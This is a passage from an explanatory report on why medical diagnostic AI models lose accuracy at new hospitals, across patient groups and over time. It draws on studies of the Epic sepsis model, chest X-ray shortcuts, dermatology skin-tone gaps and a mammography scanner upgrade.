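| Relation between data and diagnosis: P(y given x) | Possibly P(x) | One hospital orders a lactate blood test only when doctors suspect sepsis, and another orders it for every emergency patient |

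The first kind can do harm because, in practice, a model is reliable only for inputs that resemble its training cases.

The second kind appeared in the earlier example of a clinic and a screening programme, where the same test had different predictive values. Simple arithmetic can correct a model's risk scores for it. Suppose a model was built at a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, and it gives someone a risk of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. At a hospital where 2% have the disease, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 9, which is lower by a factor of 9/49. Multiplying the patient's odds by the same factor gives about 1 to 22, or a risk of 4.4%.

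The third kind can't be corrected this way, because the same input now means something else. It can occur even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared patients with and without sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in nine hospital services. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Differences in patient numbers may explain part of the gap, since smaller groups yield fewer significant results. Lactate was the only variable with a consistent link in all nine services.

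### Shortcuts in X-ray models

A model can also learn a clue that works at the hospitals that supplied its training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues described the classic case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). Using about 158,000 X-rays from three US institutions, they found that a model could identify which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.

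The hospital an X-ray came from was a useful clue to whether it showed pneumonia, because about 34% of the X-rays from one hospital did and only about 1% of those from another. Ranking the images from these two hospitals by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. A model trained on images from both reached an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two hospitals and about 0.82 on images from a third.

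Developers of the first COVID-19 models often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the collections could separate the two groups. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that AUC fell from above 0.99 to about 0.7 on images from other sources. The models had relied partly on text markers at the edges of the images and on how the patients were positioned.

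Since those two studies, developers have moved to foundation models, which they train on very large image collections before adapting them to a particular diagnosis. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten of these models on tissue slides in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). All ten still strongly encoded which centre a slide came from, probably through details such as the stain. Biological features outweighed the centre's signature in only one model, by a small margin. When a classifier built on these models named the wrong cancer type, it tended to confuse the slide with others from the same centre.

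Pretraining on more images had therefore not removed shortcuts by 2025. Models released since then may do better, but their makers would need to show this by testing them on slides or scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. Held-out images from the original hospitals can't reveal a shortcut, because it works on those images too.

### Seven retinal algorithms on the same photographs

Products on the market or close to it can differ widely in accuracy when tested on the same new population. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) compared algorithms from five companies on 311,604 retinal photographs from 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, so among 1,000 veterans with retinopathy, the least sensitive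 algorithm would have missed about 490 and the most sensitive about 140.

One algorithm found only 74% of cases of the most advanced form of the disease, fewer than the human graders in the veterans' screening service found. The companies have presumably updated their products since, so the figures are a poor guide to what a clinic can buy today. But they show how much a buyer could have gained from testing several products on its own photographs before choosing one.

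### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

The best-documented fall in accuracy involves the first sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose records software many US hospitals use. Epic developed the model on data from three healthcare organisations and released it in 2018. The model used patient records to give each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

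Researchers at Michigan then checked the scores of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%, Fierce Healthcare reported. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. It raised an alert in nearly one stay in five, but only 12% of the patients with alerts went on to have sepsis, less than double the 7% rate across all stays. Its sensitivity was 33%, so it missed about 1,700 of the 2,552 cases.

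Part of this gap came from differing definitions of sepsis rather than from moving the model to a new hospital. Epic counted cases by billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little clinical use.

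### The same model at nine hospitals

A later study used the same method to compare nine hospitals in one network, drawing on more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained each hospital's result from the study's researchers for their review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The table lists the hospitals in order of sepsis rate.

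| Sepsis rate | 4.0% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

At the two hospitals with the most sepsis, the Epic sepsis model ranked patients only slightly better than chance. It also performed worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

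That explanation fits the definitions of dataset shift, because a change in prevalence alone would not change the AUC. The other patients must have been different too. But the pattern depends heavily on the two hospitals at the right of the table. Among the remaining seven, the sepsis rate predicts accuracy poorly, so a hospital could not have used it to estimate its own result.

### Clues from the doctors' own orders

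*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) offers a further explanation, based on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers tested how well the model did using only the scores it gave before these events.

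| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a patient with an alert was no more likely to have sepsis than any other patient. The model's inputs included antibiotics. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data probably encoded "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". A doctor who has just ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis learns nothing from a later alert.

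Some of the drop occurs simply because the model has less information early in a stay. The researchers built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no orders, and its AUC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell by 0.15, so only about 0.06 of that seems to reflect its greater reliance on doctors' actions. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic replied that organisations using the model with other workflows had published evidence of benefits to patients.

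The model's reliance on doctors' orders probably also makes it less accurate at other hospitals. Doctors at different hospitals order lactate tests and cultures at different times and for different reasons, which is the third kind of dataset shift. But the time window used to measure accuracy matters at least as much. At this one hospital, the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.87 depending on which scores the researchers counted, a wider spread than between the nine hospitals. A hospital comparing two published figures for the same model should first check that both studies used the same time window.

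### Epic's revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, built from many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had already tuned it. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

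| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis rate among patients tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every one. The new version also seems to depend less on what doctors have already done. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03.

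*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy of a sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, without showing its scores to clinicians. Counting only scores from before the first lactate order cut the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, but the same restriction for antibiotics or cultures made no difference. The fall does not prove that the model relies on the lactate order, because the patients left in that analysis were probably sicker, which would make the task harder.

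The same model's scores for the same patients also gave an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

The choice of patients mattered just as much. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Hardly any of these patients had sepsis, and it is easy to give them lower scores than septic patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom doctors most need help, the AUC was 0.75. The mix of patients may also explain part of the difference between the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied. The median encounter lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, which had the highest AUCs, and about a day at Michigan and Oregon. Wong and colleagues offer an overlapping explanation, pointing to the more complex patients at Michigan and Oregon and to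 sepsis that begins in hospital, which is harder to predict.

Another gap in the Michigan result is that the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before a blood count was available, because the new model is unreliable in a patient's first hour until then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model detects none of them, its sensitivity falls from 60% to 42% when all cases are counted. This may matter little, because under the study's definition these patients already had a culture and antibiotics ordered or soon would.

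According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Northwell's review of Epic's tools

Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, searched for every outside test of Epic's prediction tools published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The table gives their pooled results for the five tools with more than one study.

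| Tool | Pooled AUC | Lowest and highest result | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.77 |

Epic's deterioration tool was about as accurate on average as the company had reported, though much less accurate in one group of 500 COVID-19 patients. For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care tools, Epic reported higher accuracy than the pooled estimates, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap.

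The review attributes at least 93% of the variation between results for each tool to real differences rather than chance. In studies this large, even small differences produce a high percentage, so the lowest and highest results are more useful to a hospital than this percentage. The averages could also overstate the tools' performance, because disappointing results are less likely to be published and the reviewers excluded studies that gave no AUC. Most of the studies did not report calibration.

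Epic told TechTarget that the review mostly covered its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate and customise them. This is fair for the sepsis model, but it does not help organisations that still run the old version.

A tool can still be useful when it is less accurate than its vendor promised. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that a sepsis model for children fell short of the vendor's figures at two emergency departments. After the departments introduced the model, however, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner. The alert prompted staff to meet and discuss the child, which may have helped even where the model's score added little. The study compared the periods before and after the model was introduced, so other changes in care could also have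 contributed.

### Sepsis Watch, a model that transferred

Duke University's hospital in North Carolina built its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, and began designing the model's emergency-department workflow in 2016. The model updates a patient's sepsis risk every hour, using fixed facts such as age and changing ones such as vital signs and medication. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 past visits to the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

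No experiment has shown why Duke's model stayed accurate elsewhere. The most likely reason is that Duke developed it for emergency departments and the researchers tested it in them, so the patients and the decisions were similar. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Duke's account of introducing the model, had warned that its evidence did not extend to other parts of a hospital. Emergency departments also see many patients who plainly do not have sepsis, which raises the AUC. This happened at Mass General Brigham, where Epic's new model reached an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department when predicting sepsis within the next eight hours.

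The two models look closer when compared by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. It was between 0.18 and 0.25 for Sepsis Watch at Summa and 0.24 for Epic's new model at Mass General Brigham. The measure depends on how common sepsis is, so it cannot show which model is better, but both would give staff many false alarms. To learn whether Sepsis Watch keeps an advantage across hospitals, researchers would have to run both models on the same patients and count only scores from before treatment.

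### What local testing can and cannot repair

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently before using it. The model scores real patients, clinicians don't see the scores, and the hospital later compares the scores with the patients' diagnoses. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly skip validating sepsis tools on their own patients.

A hospital can use a silent test to set its own threshold. The four systems in the table needed thresholds between 14 and 37 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had copied Emory's 37. Epic's end-of-life tool has the same problem, with a sensitivity at a threshold of 45 of 63% in patients with advanced cancer and 23% in older people generally.

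Moving the threshold cannot improve how a model ranks patients. If scores in sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.63 has to flag about 65% of the healthy patients to catch 80% of the sick ones. A model with an AUC of 0.90 has to flag about 17%. A hospital using the first model will have many missed cases or many false alarms at any threshold.

Retraining on local patients can improve the ranking, because it fits the model to what the data mean at that hospital. But it did not make the ranking equally good at all four systems, and it needs a lot of data. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters. The two smallest hospitals at Mass General Brigham, which serve remote areas, had a combined 11,215 in five and a half months. At that rate, even together they would need about 17 months to reach 35,000.

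Small hospitals struggle both to train a model and to test one. A hospital needs roughly 370 patients with sepsis to measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points. Those two small hospitals had 102, and would need about 20 months to reach 370. They could pool results with similar hospitals, but averaging might hide the differences they want to find.

Some errors stay hidden no matter how many patients a hospital includes. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a case that both the doctors and the model missed counted as correct, as in the studies of DERM and ChestLink. Retraining a model on such records teaches it to repeat the doctors' omissions. A definition of sepsis can also date its onset too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended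 treatment*, 153 clinicians who read real cases would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the onset time set by the most common research definition.

To find unrecognised cases, experienced clinicians must read a random sample of full records, including those of patients with low scores. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 records to check their data extraction and sepsis definitions. A fault that affects one record in 20 has about a one in six chance of not appearing in a sample of that size.

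## Why some groups of patients get more errors

A model's accuracy can also differ between groups of patients at the same hospital, and an overall figure can hide the difference. Suppose 900 patients with a disease belong to one group and 100 to another, and the model finds 90% of the cases in the first group and 60% in the second. Its overall sensitivity is 87%, but it is four times as likely to miss the disease in a patient from the smaller group.

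A model may make more errors in one group of patients because its developers had few training cases from that group, or because the training labels repeat doctors' past failures to diagnose those patients. The disease may also look different in that group's images or be less common in that group. Even when a model ranks patients equally well in two groups, it can miss more disease in one of them because the hospital applies the same threshold to everyone.

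### One threshold for everyone

Suppose a model's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, healthy patients score 0 on average and patients with the disease score 2. In group B, the averages are −0.5 and 1.5. The curves are equally far apart in both groups, so the AUC is 0.92 in each. The hospital counts every score above 1 as positive.

| | Group A, threshold 1 | Group B, threshold 1 | Group B, threshold 0.5 |
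|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease who are missed | 16% | 31% | 16% |
| Healthy patients who get a false alarm | 16% | 7% | 16% |

In group A, the threshold is one standard deviation below the average score of patients with the disease, so about 16% of them score below it, assuming their scores follow a bell curve. In group B, the threshold is only half a standard deviation below the average, so 31% of patients with the disease score below it. A developer who reported only the AUC for each group would see no difference between them.

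### Under-diagnosis in chest X-ray models

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained research models on three US collections of X-rays, separately and combined. Together the collections held 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The models predicted whether an X-ray had "no finding", and the researchers counted how often the models gave that label to patients with an abnormality.

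One collection, from a Boston hospital, also recorded race and insurance. There the models missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. They missed it even more often in some patients who belonged to more than one of these groups. For example, they missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women. In the collection from a research hospital that selects its patients, the models missed disease most often in men and people over 80, though the estimate for people over 80 was based on only 37 X-rays.

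The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were selectively labeling these patients healthy, since random errors would have raised both rates. But group B in the example has the same pattern, and the model ranks its patients as well as it ranks group A's.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) made a related objection in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, pointing out that a single threshold will produce unequal error rates when groups differ in age and in how often they are ill. In one of the collections, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women.

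If that is the explanation, different thresholds would reduce the gap. Biased labels are much harder to correct. A text-analysis program had taken the labels from radiologists' reports, so if a radiologist missed a disease, the label recorded it as absent. The researchers also tested the models against labels from the same source. Suppose 100 patients in one group have a disease and radiologists recognised it in only 80. A model that finds all 100 appears to raise 20 false alarms, while a model that misses the same 20 patients appears perfect.

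Bernhardt and colleagues argued that nobody could tell from these data whether the models were fair, and that the best remedy for biased labels would be to have the images relabelled. Their objection weakens the study's explanation, but a patient whom the model wrongly classifies as healthy faces the same delay whatever the cause.

A widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care had a labelling fault of this kind. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, it used the cost of patients' healthcare as a measure of how ill they were. People who receive less care cost less, and the algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients. Correcting the measure substantially increased the proportion of Black patients selected. The algorithm did not diagnose disease, but a diagnostic model trained on labels from billing records could make the same kind of error.

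### Skin-disease models on darker skin

Researchers can check diagnoses of skin lesions against biopsies instead of doctors' reports. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) tested three models on 440 photographs of lesions that Stanford's clinics had biopsied. They compared the two lightest skin types with the two darkest on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin by its reaction to sunlight.

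| Model | AUC, types I–II | AUC, types V–VI | Cancers found, types I–II | Cancers found, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 4% across all types | 4% across all types |

There were only 49 cancers on the lightest skin and 48 on the darkest, so the AUCs are imprecise. But the differences between the two groups in the share of cancers that ModelDerm and DeepDerm found are too large to be due to chance. HAM 10000 found hardly any cancers because its developers had chosen its threshold using other images, and that threshold was far too high for these.

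All three models also scored well below their original test AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on light skin. The Stanford lesions had been doubtful enough for a doctor to biopsy, and some were uncommon diseases. When the researchers left out the uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's AUC was about the same on light and dark skin (0.68 and 0.70). Its training data had included Asian as well as white patients. The other two models, trained mostly on white patients, still did worse on dark skin.

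A shortage of training images of darker skin is a likely cause of the performance gap between skin tones. *DermAI* (2025) notes that the largest archive of magnified skin images mainly shows lighter skin. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) describes a model whose validation data included only one case with the darkest skin type. The full study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), enlarged the Stanford collection to 656 images, and its abstract reports that further training on these images closed the gap. In the study's earlier version, training methods designed to equalise performance failed to do so without more varied images.

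Aggarwal's *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* (2021) tested whether models trained on equal numbers of images of lighter and darker skin would perform equally well. One model was trained on 150 images of lighter skin and another on 150 images of darker skin, and both had to distinguish melanoma from another skin cancer. The lighter-skin model had higher sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, according to *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*. Some lesions may contrast less with darker skin, in which case a model would need more images of it to do equally well. But with sets this small, the darker-skin images may have happened to show harder cases.

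Errors in the labels may also contribute. Dermatologists often label training images, and in the 2022 study they too did worse on dark skin. NHS England wants DERM users to keep a second read by a dermatologist for patients with black or brown skin, but for the same reason, that read may protect these patients less than it protects others.

Newer studies still find a gap. The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* reports a pooled AUC difference of 0.07. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability* also cites a 2025 test on 324 images with biopsy results, in which ChatGPT-4o was less accurate for melanoma on skin types III to VI than on lighter skin.

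Current general-purpose models may do better, but small tests cannot establish whether they do. Dolphin and Knowles (2026) found in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* that, on two of four measures, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with dermatologists about as often as another dermatologist did. Their test used 78 cases, and only about 18 of the patients reported having one of the two darkest skin types.

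### Models that can infer race from a scan

A developer cannot rule out racial differences in error rates by withholding patients' race from the model. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone, which radiologists generally believe they cannot do themselves. The models' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

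The researchers tried to find out how the models did it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone gave no more than 0.61. Removing bone-density information barely changed the result, and in most cases one-ninth of the X-ray worked almost as well as the whole image. Since the researchers could not identify the clue, a developer would not know what to remove from the image.

Race may be harder to infer from other kinds of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined heart ultrasound videos. Models predicted age and sex accurately at different institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well between institutions, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that often differ between racial groups in large patient populations.

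A model can recognise race without using it to diagnose disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, measured how much demographic information their disease models encoded. Models that encoded more of it tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the combinations they highlighted. This suggests that some models use age, sex or race as a shortcut, though a correlation cannot prove it.

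### Vision-language and pathology models

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, such as radiologists' reports. CheXzero, a research model of this kind, learned without separate disease labels, so it might have avoided some labelling bias. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared it with three radiologists on 666 chest X-rays. For three conditions, CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94, but its miss rates differed more between patient groups than the radiologists' miss rates did.

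The researchers also tested CheXzero on 48 findings in a Spanish collection of X-rays. The miss rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings. The rates for people aged 18 to 40 and people over 80 differed by more than 20 points for 45 findings. Some of these gaps are based on few patients. The largest gap between men and women, 24 points for multiple nodules, comes from 102 X-rays. The age gaps may also be partly due to using one threshold for age groups with very different disease rates.

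The differences are smaller in BiasCareVL, a newer research model. *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy ranged from 84.9% to 86.1% across Asian, Black and white patients, a narrower spread than among human experts. Its accuracy fell in the two oldest age groups. These figures do not include the miss rate in each group.

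A written description of the patient can also affect a vision-language model's diagnosis. In *Hearsay* (2026), models gave diagnoses even when they received no image, and those diagnoses varied with the demographic details in the text. If a scan fails to load, a hospital could get a plausible report based on the patient's demographic details instead of the scan. Reports may also differ between groups when the model does receive the image. *FairLLaVA* (2026) gives examples in which an existing radiology model mentioned an important condition for one group and omitted it for another, but these examples were selected and do not show how often this happens.

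In pathology, a team led by Kun-Hsing Yu tested four models under development for cancer diagnosis, according to Harvard Medical School. Accuracy differed by race, gender or age in nearly 30% of the diagnostic tasks, Dark Daily reports. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* gives the figure as 29.3% of systems rather than tasks, which cannot be right if the team tested four systems. The team then developed a correction called FAIR-Path, which reduced the differences. Larger models may also help. Mass General Brigham reported in 2024 that foundation models partly reduced such gaps in pathology.

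### Corrections that fail at another hospital

A correction can work well on the data developers designed it for and fail on other data. Yang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, using six methods, most of them intended to reduce group differences. On the Boston data, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Some corrected models closed this gap with a similar AUC.

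The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other places, examining 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five of them, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more, the gaps in Boston were only weakly related to those elsewhere. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model with equal error rates across patient groups in the manufacturer's data will also have them in its own.

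In the threshold example, suppose group B's scores are lower only because the clinics that serve it have older scanners, and the hospital corrects for this by setting B's threshold at 0.5. A second hospital copies the two thresholds but uses the same scanners for everyone. B's average scores there are 0 and 2, as in group A, so a single threshold would give both groups the same error rates. With the copied thresholds, the model misses 7% of disease in B and 16% in A, and it gives false alarms to 31% of healthy patients in B and 16% in A.

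Moving a model to a different hospital can also harm one group more than another. One model in the study had almost no gap between the sexes on X-rays from Stanford. On X-rays from Boston, its miss rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

On average, models that encoded the least demographic information had smaller gaps at new sites than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. Removing that information therefore seems more promising than equalising error rates at one hospital. But where sex or age affects the risk of a disease, removing that information could make the diagnosis worse. Harvard Medical School presents FAIR-Path as a sign that developers can make models fairer with minimal effort. The correction itself may take little effort, but developers would still have to check the result at each new hospital.

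### Which error rate should be equal

People who want a model to treat groups equally disagree about what should be equal. They usually propose the miss rate, the false-alarm rate or the predictive value. Suppose 10% of group A and 4% of group B have the disease, and the scores are as in the first example.

| | A, threshold 1 | B, threshold 1 | B, threshold 0.5 | B, threshold 1.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
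| Miss rate | 16% | 31% | 16% | 39% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 37% | 30% | 18% | 37% |

A threshold of 0.5 gives group B the same miss and false-alarm rates as group A, but a positive result is then only half as likely to be correct in B as in A. Raising B's threshold to 1.21 equalises this likelihood, called the predictive value, but the model then misses 39% of disease in B. No threshold equalises the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the predictive value together. As in the earlier comparison of a clinic and a screening programme, equal miss and false-alarm rates give a higher predictive value where the disease is more common, unless the test never gives a false alarm.

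Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that miss rates should be equal across groups even where disease frequency differs, because a higher miss rate puts a group's members at a disadvantage. In their results, the ranking of some groups reversed depending on the measure used. Women and younger patients had higher miss rates, but a "no finding" result was less likely to be wrong for them, because fewer of them were ill.

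The argument for a single threshold is that the scores are calibrated. In the example, a score of 1 corresponds to a risk of about 10% in both groups, so the hospital offers further tests to everyone at or above that risk. If it lowered the threshold to 0.5 for group B alone, it would test people in B with a 4% risk but not people in A with a 9% risk. This conflict also occurs in practice. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that, for the "no finding" label, models with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration.

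Calibration seems the better starting point when the data are sound, because it treats two people with the same risk alike. But if group B appears to have less disease only because doctors have overlooked it, the model will understate the group's risk, and the single threshold will leave even more of its disease undiagnosed. A hospital therefore needs to know how well doctors have diagnosed the disease in that group before it accepts a higher miss rate as the result of lower risk.

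Separate thresholds also have practical drawbacks. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that small groups provide too few cases to set a threshold reliably, and that each additional characteristic multiplies the number of thresholds. People do not always describe their race consistently, and US anti-discrimination rules may limit the use of race. A developer can also equalise error rates by making the model worse for the group it serves best, without improving it for any other group.

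### Little evidence from authorised devices

The studies of X-rays, race inference and pathology tested research models, and no patient's care depended on the results. The care-selection algorithm was in wide use, and the public can use ChatGPT, but neither is an authorised diagnostic device. The studies show that group differences can arise in several ways, but a hospital cannot use them to determine how large the differences are in a product it might buy.

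The manufacturer's documents may not show whether a system makes more errors in some groups of patients. The FDA's public summaries of authorised devices often give one sensitivity and one specificity for all patients, with no results by sex, age or race. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the agency relied on manufacturers' assessments and did not require external validation. Independent research does not supply the missing results either. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that studies of magnified skin images in people with darker skin rarely give sensitivity or specificity separately by skin type.

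Differences in error rates between groups are hard to detect partly because doing so requires many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 16% and 31%, a hospital needs about 120 patients with the disease in each group. If 4% of a group has the disease, the hospital has to test about 3,000 people from that group. In the IDx-DR trial, 198 people had more than mild retinopathy. A group that made up a fifth of them would have included about 40 people, enough to measure a sensitivity of 87% only to within about ten percentage points.

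## Changes after installation and how monitoring detects them

When a hospital tests a model on its own patients, it measures the model's accuracy with the scanners, patients and working habits at the time. Any of these can change later and make the model less accurate. This is called drift, meaning dataset shift that develops over time at a site already using the model.

Most AI medical devices are "locked" after approval and do not learn from new data, according to Farhad Abtahi of Sweden's Karolinska Institute, quoted by the Greek news site Newsbeast. When a locked model becomes less accurate, the cause is usually the data it receives.

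### A scanner upgrade in Scotland

Researchers in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, ran Mia, a mammography model from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on past images of 55,916 women from the region's breast screening service. Mia ranked the women well by likelihood of cancer, with an AUC of 0.95. But at the threshold Kheiron had chosen in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of them for further tests, while the service had recalled 5.0%. Nobody had previously evaluated Mia on this type of X-ray machine.

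Kheiron calculated a new threshold from a sample of the local images, which exposed a second problem. On four of the machines, the share of women Mia would recall jumped partway through the period and stayed high. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8.3% to 13.2% with the old software and 23.8% to 38.6% with the new. The first human reader's recall rate hardly changed, and Mia itself had not changed. Because the upgrades happened at different times, a change in the patients is an unlikely explanation.

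The remedy was a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. With these thresholds, Mia would have found 91.4% of the cancers that screening had detected and recalled 13.0% of the women, still more than twice the first reader's recall rate of 5.4%.

Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) appear to cite the same case in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*. They say the upgrade changed image sharpness in a way that people could hardly see. They also say recalls rose about fourfold, though the monthly rates suggest a threefold rise.

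This upgrade raised Mia's scores and caused so many false alarms that any radiologist would notice. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous. Fewer women would score above the threshold, and staff might welcome the lighter workload. If the software could also release normal results by itself, more women with cancer would get a reassuring letter.

### Other changes at a hospital

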